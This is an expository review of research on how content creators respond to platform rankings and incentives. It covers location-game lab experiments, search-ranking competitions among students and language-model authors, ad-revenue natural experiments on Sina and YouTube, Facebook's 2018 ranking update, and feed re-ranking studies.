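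According to the Experimental Economics Center's *Experiments on Product Differentiation* (2006), participants overwhelmingly chose the centre, as the classic model predicts. When they could exchange messages, most chose 0.25 and 0.75 instead, although their promises were not binding. Brown-Kruse and colleagues report more mixed results, with both competitive and collusive outcomes. Brown-Kruse and Schenk returned to the subject in *Location, cooperation and communication* (2000).

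Sellers benefited from agreeing to stay apart because customers bought less when they had to travel further. Suppose a customer buys one unit from a seller next door, half a unit from one half a line away, and nothing from one at the far end. Sellers at 1/4 and 3/4 then sell 0.44 units each per round, compared with 0.375 each at the centre. A seller who breaks the agreement does best by jumping to 0.55 and selling 0.49 units for one round, but the rival can respond by moving to the centre permanently. The seller gains about 0.06 units once, then loses about 0.06 in each remaining round, of which there are seven on average. Staying apart can therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game even without messages, though participants seldom reached it without them.

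Creators who divide a fixed audience have no such reason to cooperate, because each gets half of the users whether both are at the centre or one is at 1/4 and the other at 3/4. They would gain from keeping apart only if poorly served users watched less or left.

### Four sellers

With four sellers, the classic model predicts two at 1/4 and two at 3/4. In *The East End, the West End, and King's Cross*, Huck, Müller and Vriend (2002) found that participants' choices formed three clusters instead of the predicted two, one near each predicted position and one at the midpoint. The midpoint became more prominent over time, while other positions that stood out at first, except the predicted ones, faded.

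Huck and colleagues connect this pattern to players' best replies to one another. A seller who moves from a pair at 1/4 or 3/4 to the midpoint loses no customers. The former partner, now alone, can then raise their share from 3/8 to almost 1/2 by moving next to the midpoint, which breaks up the paired arrangement.

Customers may benefit from this failure. With pairs at 1/4 and 3/4, the mismatch cost is 1/8. If one or two of the four sellers are at the midpoint and the others still cover 1/4 and 3/4, the cost falls to 3/32, halfway to the minimum of 1/16. But if all four are at the midpoint, it rises to 1/4.

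Convergence also depends on when players can move. Kephart and Friedman (2015), in *Hotelling revisits the lab*, largely reproduced the failure to converge when four players moved simultaneously in rounds, but players who could move at any time clearly approached the predicted pairs. Creators' situation is more like the game in rounds because, although they can change what they make at any time, they may wait days or weeks to learn how an audience responds.

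Hanaki, Tanimura and Vriend (2017), in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Revisited*, offer a reason to expect crowding at the centre. They note that experiments with three and four players both found more central choices than the theory predicts. In their model, each player picks the position that would do best against the others' positions in the last period, except that one time in a thousand the player picks at random. With three or more players, all of them are clustered near the centre almost all of the time, and none of the pure equilibria persists in the long run.

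As in the two-creator game, the best reply to a cluster is to stand just beside it, on the longer side of the line. Players keep moving past one another this way, so the cluster moves gradually towards the centre.

The earlier conclusion that many creators would serve users well therefore depends on the creators reaching an equilibrium. If they cluster at the centre instead, adding creators doesn't help, and the mismatch with n creators is n times the lowest possible.

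Real players may be less short-sighted than these simulated ones. Hanaki and colleagues get similar results when players move one at a time, so taking turns alone can't explain the convergence that Kephart and Friedman saw. Perhaps people who see rivals respond within seconds stop making moves that benefit them only until the next response.

### Authors who compete for a search ranking

Experiments with positions on a line are easy to compare with theory, but creators on platforms produce content. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, asked 52 students to write short texts that would rank highly for search queries such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet". Usually five students competed for each of the 31 queries, and every student worked on three. They started from a relevant example and could write up to 150 words. From the second of eight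 rounds, they saw their rivals' latest texts in ranked order, but they never learned how the ranking worked. Higher ranks earned extra exam credit, which in the later rounds was one point for first place, two-thirds for second and one-third for third.

No student won more than 11 of a possible 24 times, and most never held first place for more than three rounds in a row. Raifer and colleagues looked at texts that had lost at least four rounds before winning. These texts gradually became more like earlier winners in their use of query words, their repetitiveness and their share of common words such as "the", whether they had started above or below the winners on these measures.

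A statistical model with no information about the ranking rule could often predict which losing author would win next. It used 15 measures of how each text had changed and how similar it was to the previous winner's text. In rounds where the winner changed, it predicted the new winner about 75% of the time, compared with 24% for a random guess. Imitation explained only part of the authors' success, since adding words from the query helped whether or not the previous winner had used them.

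Raifer and colleagues also explain why imitation makes sense. Suppose texts lie on a line, and the ranking score rises up to an unknown point and falls beyond it. If a text at 0.6 beats one at 0.3 and one at 0.9, the best point must be between 0.3 and 0.9, so the author at 0.3 should move right and the author at 0.9 should move left. If changing a text takes a little effort, each of these two authors makes the smallest move that could win, while the winner stays put. Authors who behave like this minimise their worst-case regret, the most they could lose by not knowing the ranking rule.

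This convergence has a different cause from convergence in Hotelling's model. A shop owner moves closer to a rival to take the customers who live between them, whereas these writers move closer to the winner's text because they can learn from it what the search engine rewards. They would converge on that text even if it suited few readers, because the ranker is, in Hotelling's terms, the only customer in each contest.

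*Competitive Retrieval* (2024) is slightly closer to the location game because each author competes for several queries on the same topic with a single document. It proves that an equilibrium need not exist, and finds that human authors still copy from highly ranked documents.

The share of relevant texts fell during the 2017 competition, partly because of the rules. From the second round, the ranking rewarded students for moving away from the original example, which was relevant, and many did so by adding noise or irrelevant material. The ranking also put exact copies at the bottom, so students could not have all submitted the same text without losing their places.

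Evidence from ordinary websites is weaker. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) finds that some changes to real web pages over time resemble those in student competitions, but it has no direct evidence that the pages' authors were trying to rank for the queries studied.

### Following a false leader

If authors imitate whatever is at the top, a search engine can influence what they write by choosing which text ranks first. In *Driving the Herd*, Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2021) tested this with 100 students in 240 five-round competitions, with two students in each. The other competing texts came from the 2017 contest, but the students didn't know this. In most competitions, the experimenters put a text of their own at the top, regardless of its score.

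Students followed the false leader in several ways:

| Text placed at the top | What students did |
|---|---|
| Covers one subtopic, such as the flag of Barbados for the query "barbados" | Moved closer to that text than to one on another subtopic that they had not seen |
| Contains the query words but doesn't answer the query | Wrote far fewer relevant texts |
| Is relevant but very short, about 30 words on average | Shortened their texts sharply over the first four rounds |
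| Is relevant but contains none of the query words | Removed query words, then put some back |

The last result is the most striking because the students were taking a course on search and knew that query words usually help, yet they trusted the ranking over their own knowledge. They probably reversed course in part because the real ranking rule rewarded query words, so students who removed them would have seen their texts drop in the ranking. Texts in the short-leader competitions also grew slightly longer in the final round.

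In control competitions with no planted text, relevance fluctuated but ended close to where it had begun. Imitation therefore doesn't always make content worse. Its effect depends on what is ranked at the top, so a platform that promotes a poor post by mistake can lower the quality of later posts. This risk on the creator side adds to the effects of false popularity on listeners and readers.

Goren and colleagues also changed the ranking rule so that it favoured texts resembling known material on one subtopic. The vocabulary of students' texts moved towards that subtopic even more than it did with a planted leader. However, human judges found no significant difference between the texts' relevance to the favoured subtopic and to the other one under the biased rule, whereas they rated texts in the planted-leader competitions as significantly more relevant to the favoured subtopic. Students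 may have used more of the words that the rule rewarded without writing much more about the subtopic.

### Language models as authors

Student competitions are hard to repeat at scale, so Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, built a simulator in which language models revise the texts. Each competition ran for 30 rounds on 30 queries, with four or five authors per query. The models received earlier texts with information about their ranks, and instructions to stay faithful to their original text. One version also discouraged copying.

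The models reduced the diversity of texts more than human authors had in an earlier competition with 15 queries, four students per query and seven rounds. It is unclear how much of this came from competition, because all the simulated authors in a given competition used the same language model and differed only in an assigned persona, such as a student or an English teacher. They might have produced similar texts without any ranking. Having the models revise their texts for 30 rounds without seeing ranks or rivals' work would help test this. The models were also small ones from 2024, and more capable models might find better strategies than imitation.

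The choice of language model affected the results more than the choice of ranking function did. This seems to conflict with the success of the biased ranking rule in the student experiment, but that rule favoured a different subject. The simulator's three ranking functions all measured how well a text matched the query, so they probably rewarded similar texts.

*RLRF* (2025) trains language-model authors on feedback from the ranking. A trained author outperformed untrained ones, but its advantage had shrunk by round 30 as the others improved and all of them moved towards similar, highly relevant texts. The texts became even more similar when several trained authors competed against each other.

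A platform can try to prevent this by rewarding variety. *Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025) studies rankings based on both a document's relevance and how much it differs from the others. According to *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026), earlier work found that such rankings reduce herding. X's penalty for posts that resemble one another could have a similar effect on creators if they notice the penalty. A creator who sees only that a copied format did badly may think the format itself was the problem.

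### A test with popularity feedback

None of these experiments combines a choice of position with an audience that responds to popularity. In the location games, a seller who led in the last round has no advantage in the next. The search rankings score texts by their content, not by clicks, so an author who falls behind can return to the top with one good revision. These contests also have only a handful of competitors, and rewriting 150 words takes far less work than making a new series of videos. The experiment by Gautheron and colleagues comes closer, since participants edited images for others to choose and sometimes saw popularity counts. But the images have no positions on a line, which are needed to calculate an equilibrium.

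A direct test of Fournier and Schröder's game would need participants to act as both creators and users. Two creators would choose positions and earn money in proportion to their audience. Perhaps twenty users would each be assigned a taste on the line. A user's pay would rise with the chosen creator's audience share, multiplied by *a*, and fall with the distance between the user's taste and the creator's position. Users could switch creators until the audience shares stopped changing. Because real people would decide how the audience divided, creators would have to form their own beliefs about how it would divide after a move.

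If half of the users start with each creator, the three beliefs give different predictions:

| Popularity weight a | Starting positions | Optimists | Neutral creators | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 and 0.6 | go to the centre | go to the centre | go to the centre |
| 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.6 | never settle | go to the centre | stay |
| 0.6 | 0.25 and 0.75 | never settle | never settle | stay |

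The sessions with *a* = 0 control for inertia. If creators also stay at 0.4 and 0.6 in those sessions, then staying there when *a* = 0.2 is not evidence of pessimism.

Positions alone would not show what creators believe, so the experimenters should also ask them what share they expect after a possible move and pay them for accurate forecasts. For example, they could ask what happens if *a* is 0.6, both creators are at the centre and one moves to the end of the line. An optimist should say 100%, a neutral creator 64% and a pessimist zero. Someone who uses Tolotti and Yepez's weighting should say 8%. Forecasts from the first few rounds would be the most informative, because creators would later learn how their group of users behaves.

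The experimenters could also vary what happens to followers after a creator moves. In some sessions, all users would start with the rival and have to switch back to the creator who moved. In others, they would stay with that creator unless they chose to leave. With *a* = 0.2, creators should learn with experience to stay apart in the first case and to move closer in the second.

A final set of sessions could test the exposure account by paying users only for closeness and listing the more popular creator first. Users would have to open an item to learn how far it was from their taste, since otherwise they could ignore the order. The experimenters could then measure the mismatch cost directly and compare it with sessions that used a random order.

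## What happened on deployed platforms

Creators on real platforms have years of work and a following at stake, which a laboratory contest can't reproduce. Researchers can't assign positions to these creators, so they study how creators respond to changes they don't control. On a Chinese blogging site and on YouTube, the change was a new way to earn money from ads. The bloggers moved towards popular subjects, while the YouTubers moved away from them.

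### Bloggers who began to earn from ads

The portal Sina hosted blogs for free and at first put no ads on them. In September 2007, it announced without warning that bloggers could carry ads and keep half the revenue. After a trial with invited bloggers, it opened the programme in April 2008 to anyone whose blog had attracted at least 700 page views a week for four weeks. Bloggers initially earned about 69 US cents per 1,000 ad views regardless of topic, so their incentives were close to those in the location game.

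Sun and Zhu (2013), in *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization*, compared 4,200 bloggers who joined after April 2008 with 26,974 who never did, using 4.4 million posts. They measured position by the tags on each post. Every month they ranked all tags by page views and counted a post as popular if it had one of the top 150. In August 2007, the top tags included "stock market", "gossip" and the name of the actress Fan Bingbing.

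| Period | Popular posts, bloggers who eventually joined | Popular posts, bloggers who never joined |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| Trial | 33.1% | 12.4% |
| Open to all | 41.2% | 12.5% |

The gap between the two groups widened by 13 percentage points. Controlling for differences between bloggers and between months, Sun and Zhu estimate an effect of 7 points when measured from the date each blogger joined, and 9 to 13 points when measured from the announcement. About half of the 13-point increase came from posts about the stock market, celebrities and sex.

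Bloggers chose whether to join and needed readers to qualify, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Someone who took up celebrity gossip for another reason would have gained readers and might then have joined. Sun and Zhu therefore predict who joined from how long and how often each person had been blogging, since both made it easier to reach 700 views. The resulting 13-point estimate is valid only if experienced and frequent bloggers weren't already moving towards popular subjects for other reasons.

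The measure of position also has a weakness. A tag's rank depends on page views, including those of the bloggers who joined, and these bloggers wrote 44% of the posts. If their audiences grew, some of their tags could have entered the top 150 even though the bloggers kept writing about the same subjects.

Even if the whole shift is real, it doesn't prove that bloggers crowded into popular subjects at readers' expense. Popular posts made up 23% of all posts but received 63% of page views, so the average popular post got nearly six times as many views as the average post on another subject. In the models where creators spread out in proportion to users' interests, creators would move into popular subjects until such a gap closed. Part of the gap arises because Sun and Zhu define popularity by views, but it still suggests that popular subjects were not yet oversupplied.

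Posts also improved by several measures, including length, the number of pictures and how often readers bookmarked them. Sun and Zhu conclude that the overall effect on readers is ambiguous, because those with niche tastes may find less to read while others get better posts. The classic location game does not model this gain in quality.

Bloggers with moderately popular blogs changed the most. Sun and Zhu suggest that the most popular bloggers had little room to change, because they already wrote good posts about popular subjects. The shift did not fade before the study period ended in January 2009.

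### YouTubers who could show more ads

YouTube used to allow only one ad break in a video shorter than ten minutes and any number in a longer one. Few creators seem to have known this until November 2015, when YouTube launched an editing tool that made the option obvious. A creator whose videos usually ran nine minutes could easily cross the threshold, while one who made three-minute videos would have found it much harder.

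Kerkhof (2021), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, uses this difference to study 10,599 German creators who carried ads and whose typical video had been shorter than ten minutes. The paper's measure of position resembles Sun and Zhu's. A video counts as mainstream if it has at least one keyword that ranked in the top 1% by views in the video's category that month. About 45% of videos qualified.

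For each extra minute in a creator's typical video length before the change, the creator was 2.9 percentage points more likely to start making noticeably more videos of ten to fourteen minutes, and their later videos were 0.6 points less likely to be mainstream. If typical length affected content only by making the extra ad breaks easier to get, then gaining that option made a video about 20 percentage points less likely to be mainstream (0.6/2.9).

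A direct comparison between creators who lengthened their videos and those who didn't shows almost no difference in content. Kerkhof's explanation is that commercially minded creators are more likely both to lengthen their videos and to make mainstream ones, which hides the effect. This is plausible, but it means the 20-point figure depends on the assumption behind the division. That assumption fails if longer videos suit different subjects regardless of their ads. Creators had to make longer videos to get the extra ad breaks, so the study can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of ads.

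Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm* describes creators and media companies also making longer videos because the ranking rewarded watch time. But a general preference for watch time would not explain two patterns that Kerkhof finds after November 2015. Many videos ended just past the ten-minute mark, and only creators who carried ads increased their share of videos between ten and fourteen minutes.

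Kerkhof explains the move away from mainstream content by treating ads as a price. Viewers dislike interruptions, so a creator who adds an ad break risks losing viewers to rivals who make similar videos. That risk is smaller in a niche with few rivals. Sellers in location models with prices keep apart for the same reason, and a creator who controls the number of ad breaks sets a kind of price.

Other results support this explanation. Creators also became about 20 percentage points less likely to make a video on a subject that many others covered, and viewers became less likely to switch between creators. The effect came from channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, which had more to gain from extra ads. Kerkhof kept the main finding and the explanation in the version published in *The Economic Journal* in 2024.

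The number of ad breaks may have changed very little, however. Among 500 randomly chosen creators with ads, the average in videos of ten minutes or more rose from 0.86 to 1.04. That average includes many creators who didn't respond to the new tool, so those who did may have added more, but the increase still seems small compared with a 20-point change in content.

Kerkhof's account also explains why Sina's bloggers went the other way. The ads on their blogs disappeared after two or three seconds and bloggers couldn't add more, so they could earn more only by attracting more readers. YouTubers already earned money from their audience, and the new tool made it easier to earn more from each viewer. The classic game predicts the direction of change on Sina, but predicting it on YouTube requires adding something like a price.

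In both cases the creators' rewards changed, while the ranking of their content did not. The two studies show that many creators will change subject for money, but they don't measure how popularity feedback affects their choices.

### One creator, many positions

A creator in the location game occupies a single point, but real creators publish many items and can change the mix. After Sina opened its programme to everyone, the bloggers who joined still wrote most of their posts on less popular subjects. Kerkhof finds that a typical video has about sixteen keywords, so YouTubers could change the mix within a single video. Hron and colleagues come closest to this in theory by interpreting random positions as a fixed mix of content.

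A change in the share of popular content is a poor measure of how well a platform serves niche users. The mismatch cost depends on whether each user can find something close to their taste, and a niche post doesn't become less useful when the same person also writes about celebrities. If a blogger goes from 20 posts a month, 28% of them on popular subjects, to 25 posts a month, 41% of them on popular subjects, the number of posts on other subjects stays between 14 and 15. Sina's bloggers did post more often after the programme began. On YouTube, creators who gained the option of extra ad breaks uploaded about two more videos a month, while their output of mainstream videos fell only slightly.

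Creators also care about things other than their audience. A summary in NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes creators who became less active on a platform after it launched an AI tool and more active on another after it banned AI. They worried about being replaced, low-quality work and copyright. In the location game, creators can respond only by moving along the line, but these creators changed how much they contributed to each platform.

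Creators who respond to a ranking respond to what they believe it rewards. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites earlier research in which some creators adjusted their work because they thought recommendation systems favoured provocative content. People who believe this may make clickbait or conspiracy-themed posts to be seen more widely. Some creators also thought that toxic comments under their posts might help. Even if these beliefs are wrong, they can change what people publish, much as a text that experimenters planted at the top of a search ranking changed what students wrote.

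### Facebook's 2018 update

In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, said the change would boost news that people shared and discussed, and that news they read without discussing would reach fewer people. Germano and colleagues treat the update as an increase in η, the extra weight their ranking model gives to likes and shares.

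Internal documents made public in 2021 describe how this worked for publishers and politicians. When a user might share a public post, the system predicted how many reactions, comments and further shares would follow among the user's friends, and it promoted the post accordingly. According to one document, this part of the ranking did not count whether the user would like a newspaper's post, so publishers benefited by posting things that users would pass on to their friends. A post could therefore do well even if it was far from what the user wanted to read, as long as the user's friends were likely to respond to it.

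Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021 that, according to Facebook's internal research, the ranking update had led one Polish party's social media team to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative ones. They also reported that Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, had complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive content and put pressure on his staff to make more of it.

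This is direct testimony that a ranking change altered what creators made, but it comes from people with a reason to blame Facebook, and the 80% figure is one team's own estimate. A party can also attack its opponents more often without changing its policies, so this change in tone is more like the tricks in the clickbait model than a move along Hotelling's line.

Germano and colleagues looked for effects on voters. In Italy, they used Ipsos polls from June 2017 to June 2018. The polls did not ask about Facebook, so they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not. Facebook reached almost 80% of Italian internet users at the time. In the US, they used Pew Research Center surveys from 2016 to 2019, which let them compare Facebook users with users of other social media.

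| Country | Outcome | Average before the update | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Places self outside the centre, centre-left and centre-right | 36% | +4.6 to +5.8 points |
| Italy | Affective polarisation index | 1.21 | +0.05 to +0.07 |
| US | Calls self very liberal or very conservative | 19% | +4.4 to +7.3 points |

Affective polarisation is warmth towards one's own party combined with hostility towards others. In the article's table, the Italian increase is 0.067 and the standard deviation is 0.57, which makes the effect about 0.12 of a standard deviation. The article describes it as around 0.9, which seems to be a slip.

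In Italy, the difference in self-described positions became statistically significant only in the third month after the update, and the country had held a general election in March. Germano and colleagues repeated the analysis without January to March and found somewhat larger effects. That rules out a temporary difference during the campaign as the explanation, but the remaining months all come after the election, so the election's lasting effects could still explain the result.

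The US comparison has a better measure of Facebook use but much less data. Only three survey rounds came before the update, spread over 19 months, so it is hard to tell whether the two groups were already diverging. Germano and colleagues find no significant sign of this. Their analysis also compares groups instead of tracking how each person changed. If moderate people left Facebook faster than others in 2018, the remaining users would look more extreme even if nobody had changed their mind.

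The update also reduced the weight of reactions from people who were not a user's friends to between 0.3 and 0.5 of the normal weight, which made rankings more personalised. In Germano and colleagues' model, personalisation increases polarisation too, so even a sound estimate of the update's effect would not isolate the effect of the extra weight on shares.

The location game assumes that users' tastes are fixed, which is false if the update changed people's politics. A user who becomes more extreme after seeing extreme posts ends up closer to those posts, so the mismatch cost falls as polarisation rises. A lower mismatch cost then no longer means that the platform serves its users better.

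In later experiments, researchers working with Meta, Facebook's owner, removed reshared posts from some users' feeds, gave others a chronological feed, and showed others less from like-minded sources. None of these changes affected polarisation, according to Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Removing reshares is roughly the opposite of what Facebook did in 2018, so the update may never have had the effect that the surveys suggest. Or it may have worked mainly by changing what parties and publishers posted, which an experiment on a sample of users can't undo.

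### New rankings for 9,386 people

Stray and colleagues tested alternatives to the platforms' own rankings without the platforms' cooperation. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the top 30 to 50 posts on Facebook, Reddit and X and could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared. The experiment ran for six months around the US presidential election of November 2024. The extension left the feed unchanged for a control group and applied one of five new rankings to each remaining participant's feed.

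| Ranking | What it changed | Effect on affective polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took typically conservative positions, or the reverse | Not significant |
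| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on subjects matched to the user, from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, with a combined reduction of 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between participants' feelings towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 points. Affective polarisation in the US has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. The effect is small, but the extension did not cover mobile apps, where most people use social media.

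The new feeds lowered an index of participants' recent experiences on the platforms by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these rankings may have upset people with negative news or uncomfortable political content, and may have replaced posts they valued with posts from accounts they didn't follow. This fits the earlier distinction between mismatch and polarisation, because a feed that moves people away from their own side can reduce hostility but still suit them less well.

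The effects on time spent were small and varied by platform. Participants spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that one can't assume every platform already has the best possible trade-off between its business and the public good. The increase on X is less surprising because maximising predicted actions such as likes and replies doesn't necessarily maximise time spent.

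In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested Twitter's engagement ranking by asking users which posts they wanted to see. Users did not prefer the ranking's political tweets to those in a chronological feed, and Stray and colleagues add that the recommended political tweets left users angry or sad. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by users' stated preferences instead, people got fewer angry and partisan tweets, but possibly more from their own side.

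These results weaken the case for using engagement to measure how close a post is to a user's taste. If people engage with political posts they would rather not see, a platform can't measure mismatch cost from clicks and replies.

### What experiments on users leave out

Experiments that re-rank a few thousand feeds barely change creators' incentives, and neither do the platforms' own tests of engagement ranking. They therefore measure how much users lose when the feed doesn't pick the best existing posts (selection loss), but not how much users lose when creators respond to the ranking by not making the posts that would have suited users best (repositioning loss).

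The difference can be large. Suppose both creators in the classic game are at the centre, and a researcher tests different rankings on a user at 0.1. Every ranking shows that user content at 0.5, which is 0.4 away, so the researcher finds that ranking makes no difference. If the creators were at 1/4 and 3/4, the nearest content would be only 0.15 away. Selection adds nothing to any user's mismatch in this game, and average mismatch doubles entirely because of where the creators are.

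Experiments like this can also make a beneficial rule look useless or harmful. Ben-Porat and colleagues' mediator sometimes sends users to a more distant creator, and the benefit appears only when creators see the rule applied to their whole audience and move in response. A small test would therefore show no benefit at best.

Chan's *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* describes an experiment that directly changed the role of popularity by leaving some highly popular creators out of the recommendations for one group of users. The experiment was designed to study both what people produce and what they watch. But the excluded creators could still reach everyone outside that group, so their incentives changed much less than they would under a platform-wide rule.

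Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture what would happen if a platform applied one of their rankings to everyone. They think six months was long enough to measure lasting effects, because users usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months. That argument applies only to users. They expect further benefits from creators, since journalists and politicians might become more constructive if constructive posts reached more people.

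This may well happen, but creators could also learn to game the software that scores their posts. A politician might add a few compassionate phrases to the same attack, or avoid words that the software classifies as toxic. The clickbait model predicts this whenever tricks take less effort than quality. An experiment with fixed content tests a ranking on posts whose writers were not trying to exploit it, so it could overstate the benefit as easily as understate it.

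To measure repositioning, a platform would have to change the ranking for most of a creator's audience. It could randomly assign a new ranking to some of a set of language communities that share few creators, then track what creators post and how well it suits users for several months. The study would need many communities, because each counts as one observation regardless of its size.

### When the recommender learns from the experiment

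Even with creators' output fixed, the ranking can change during an experiment. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign of sleep reminders meant to reduce late-night use of a short-video platform. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75% and total use of the platform by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended.

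Luo's explanation is that the campaign forced the recommender to explore by showing users content they liked much more than the system had predicted. Their reactions became training data, and after the campaign ended, the recommender continued to use what it had learned from them. It would not have learned this from users' ordinary behaviour.

This loop resembles the one that drives popularity feedback, but it occurs on a live platform. A recommender that rarely shows some kind of content gets little evidence that people want it, so it keeps showing that content rarely. A temporary push can then move the system to a different pattern that sustains itself. A platform with more than one stable outcome would behave this way, but a few weeks is too short to distinguish a new stable outcome from a slow return to the old one.
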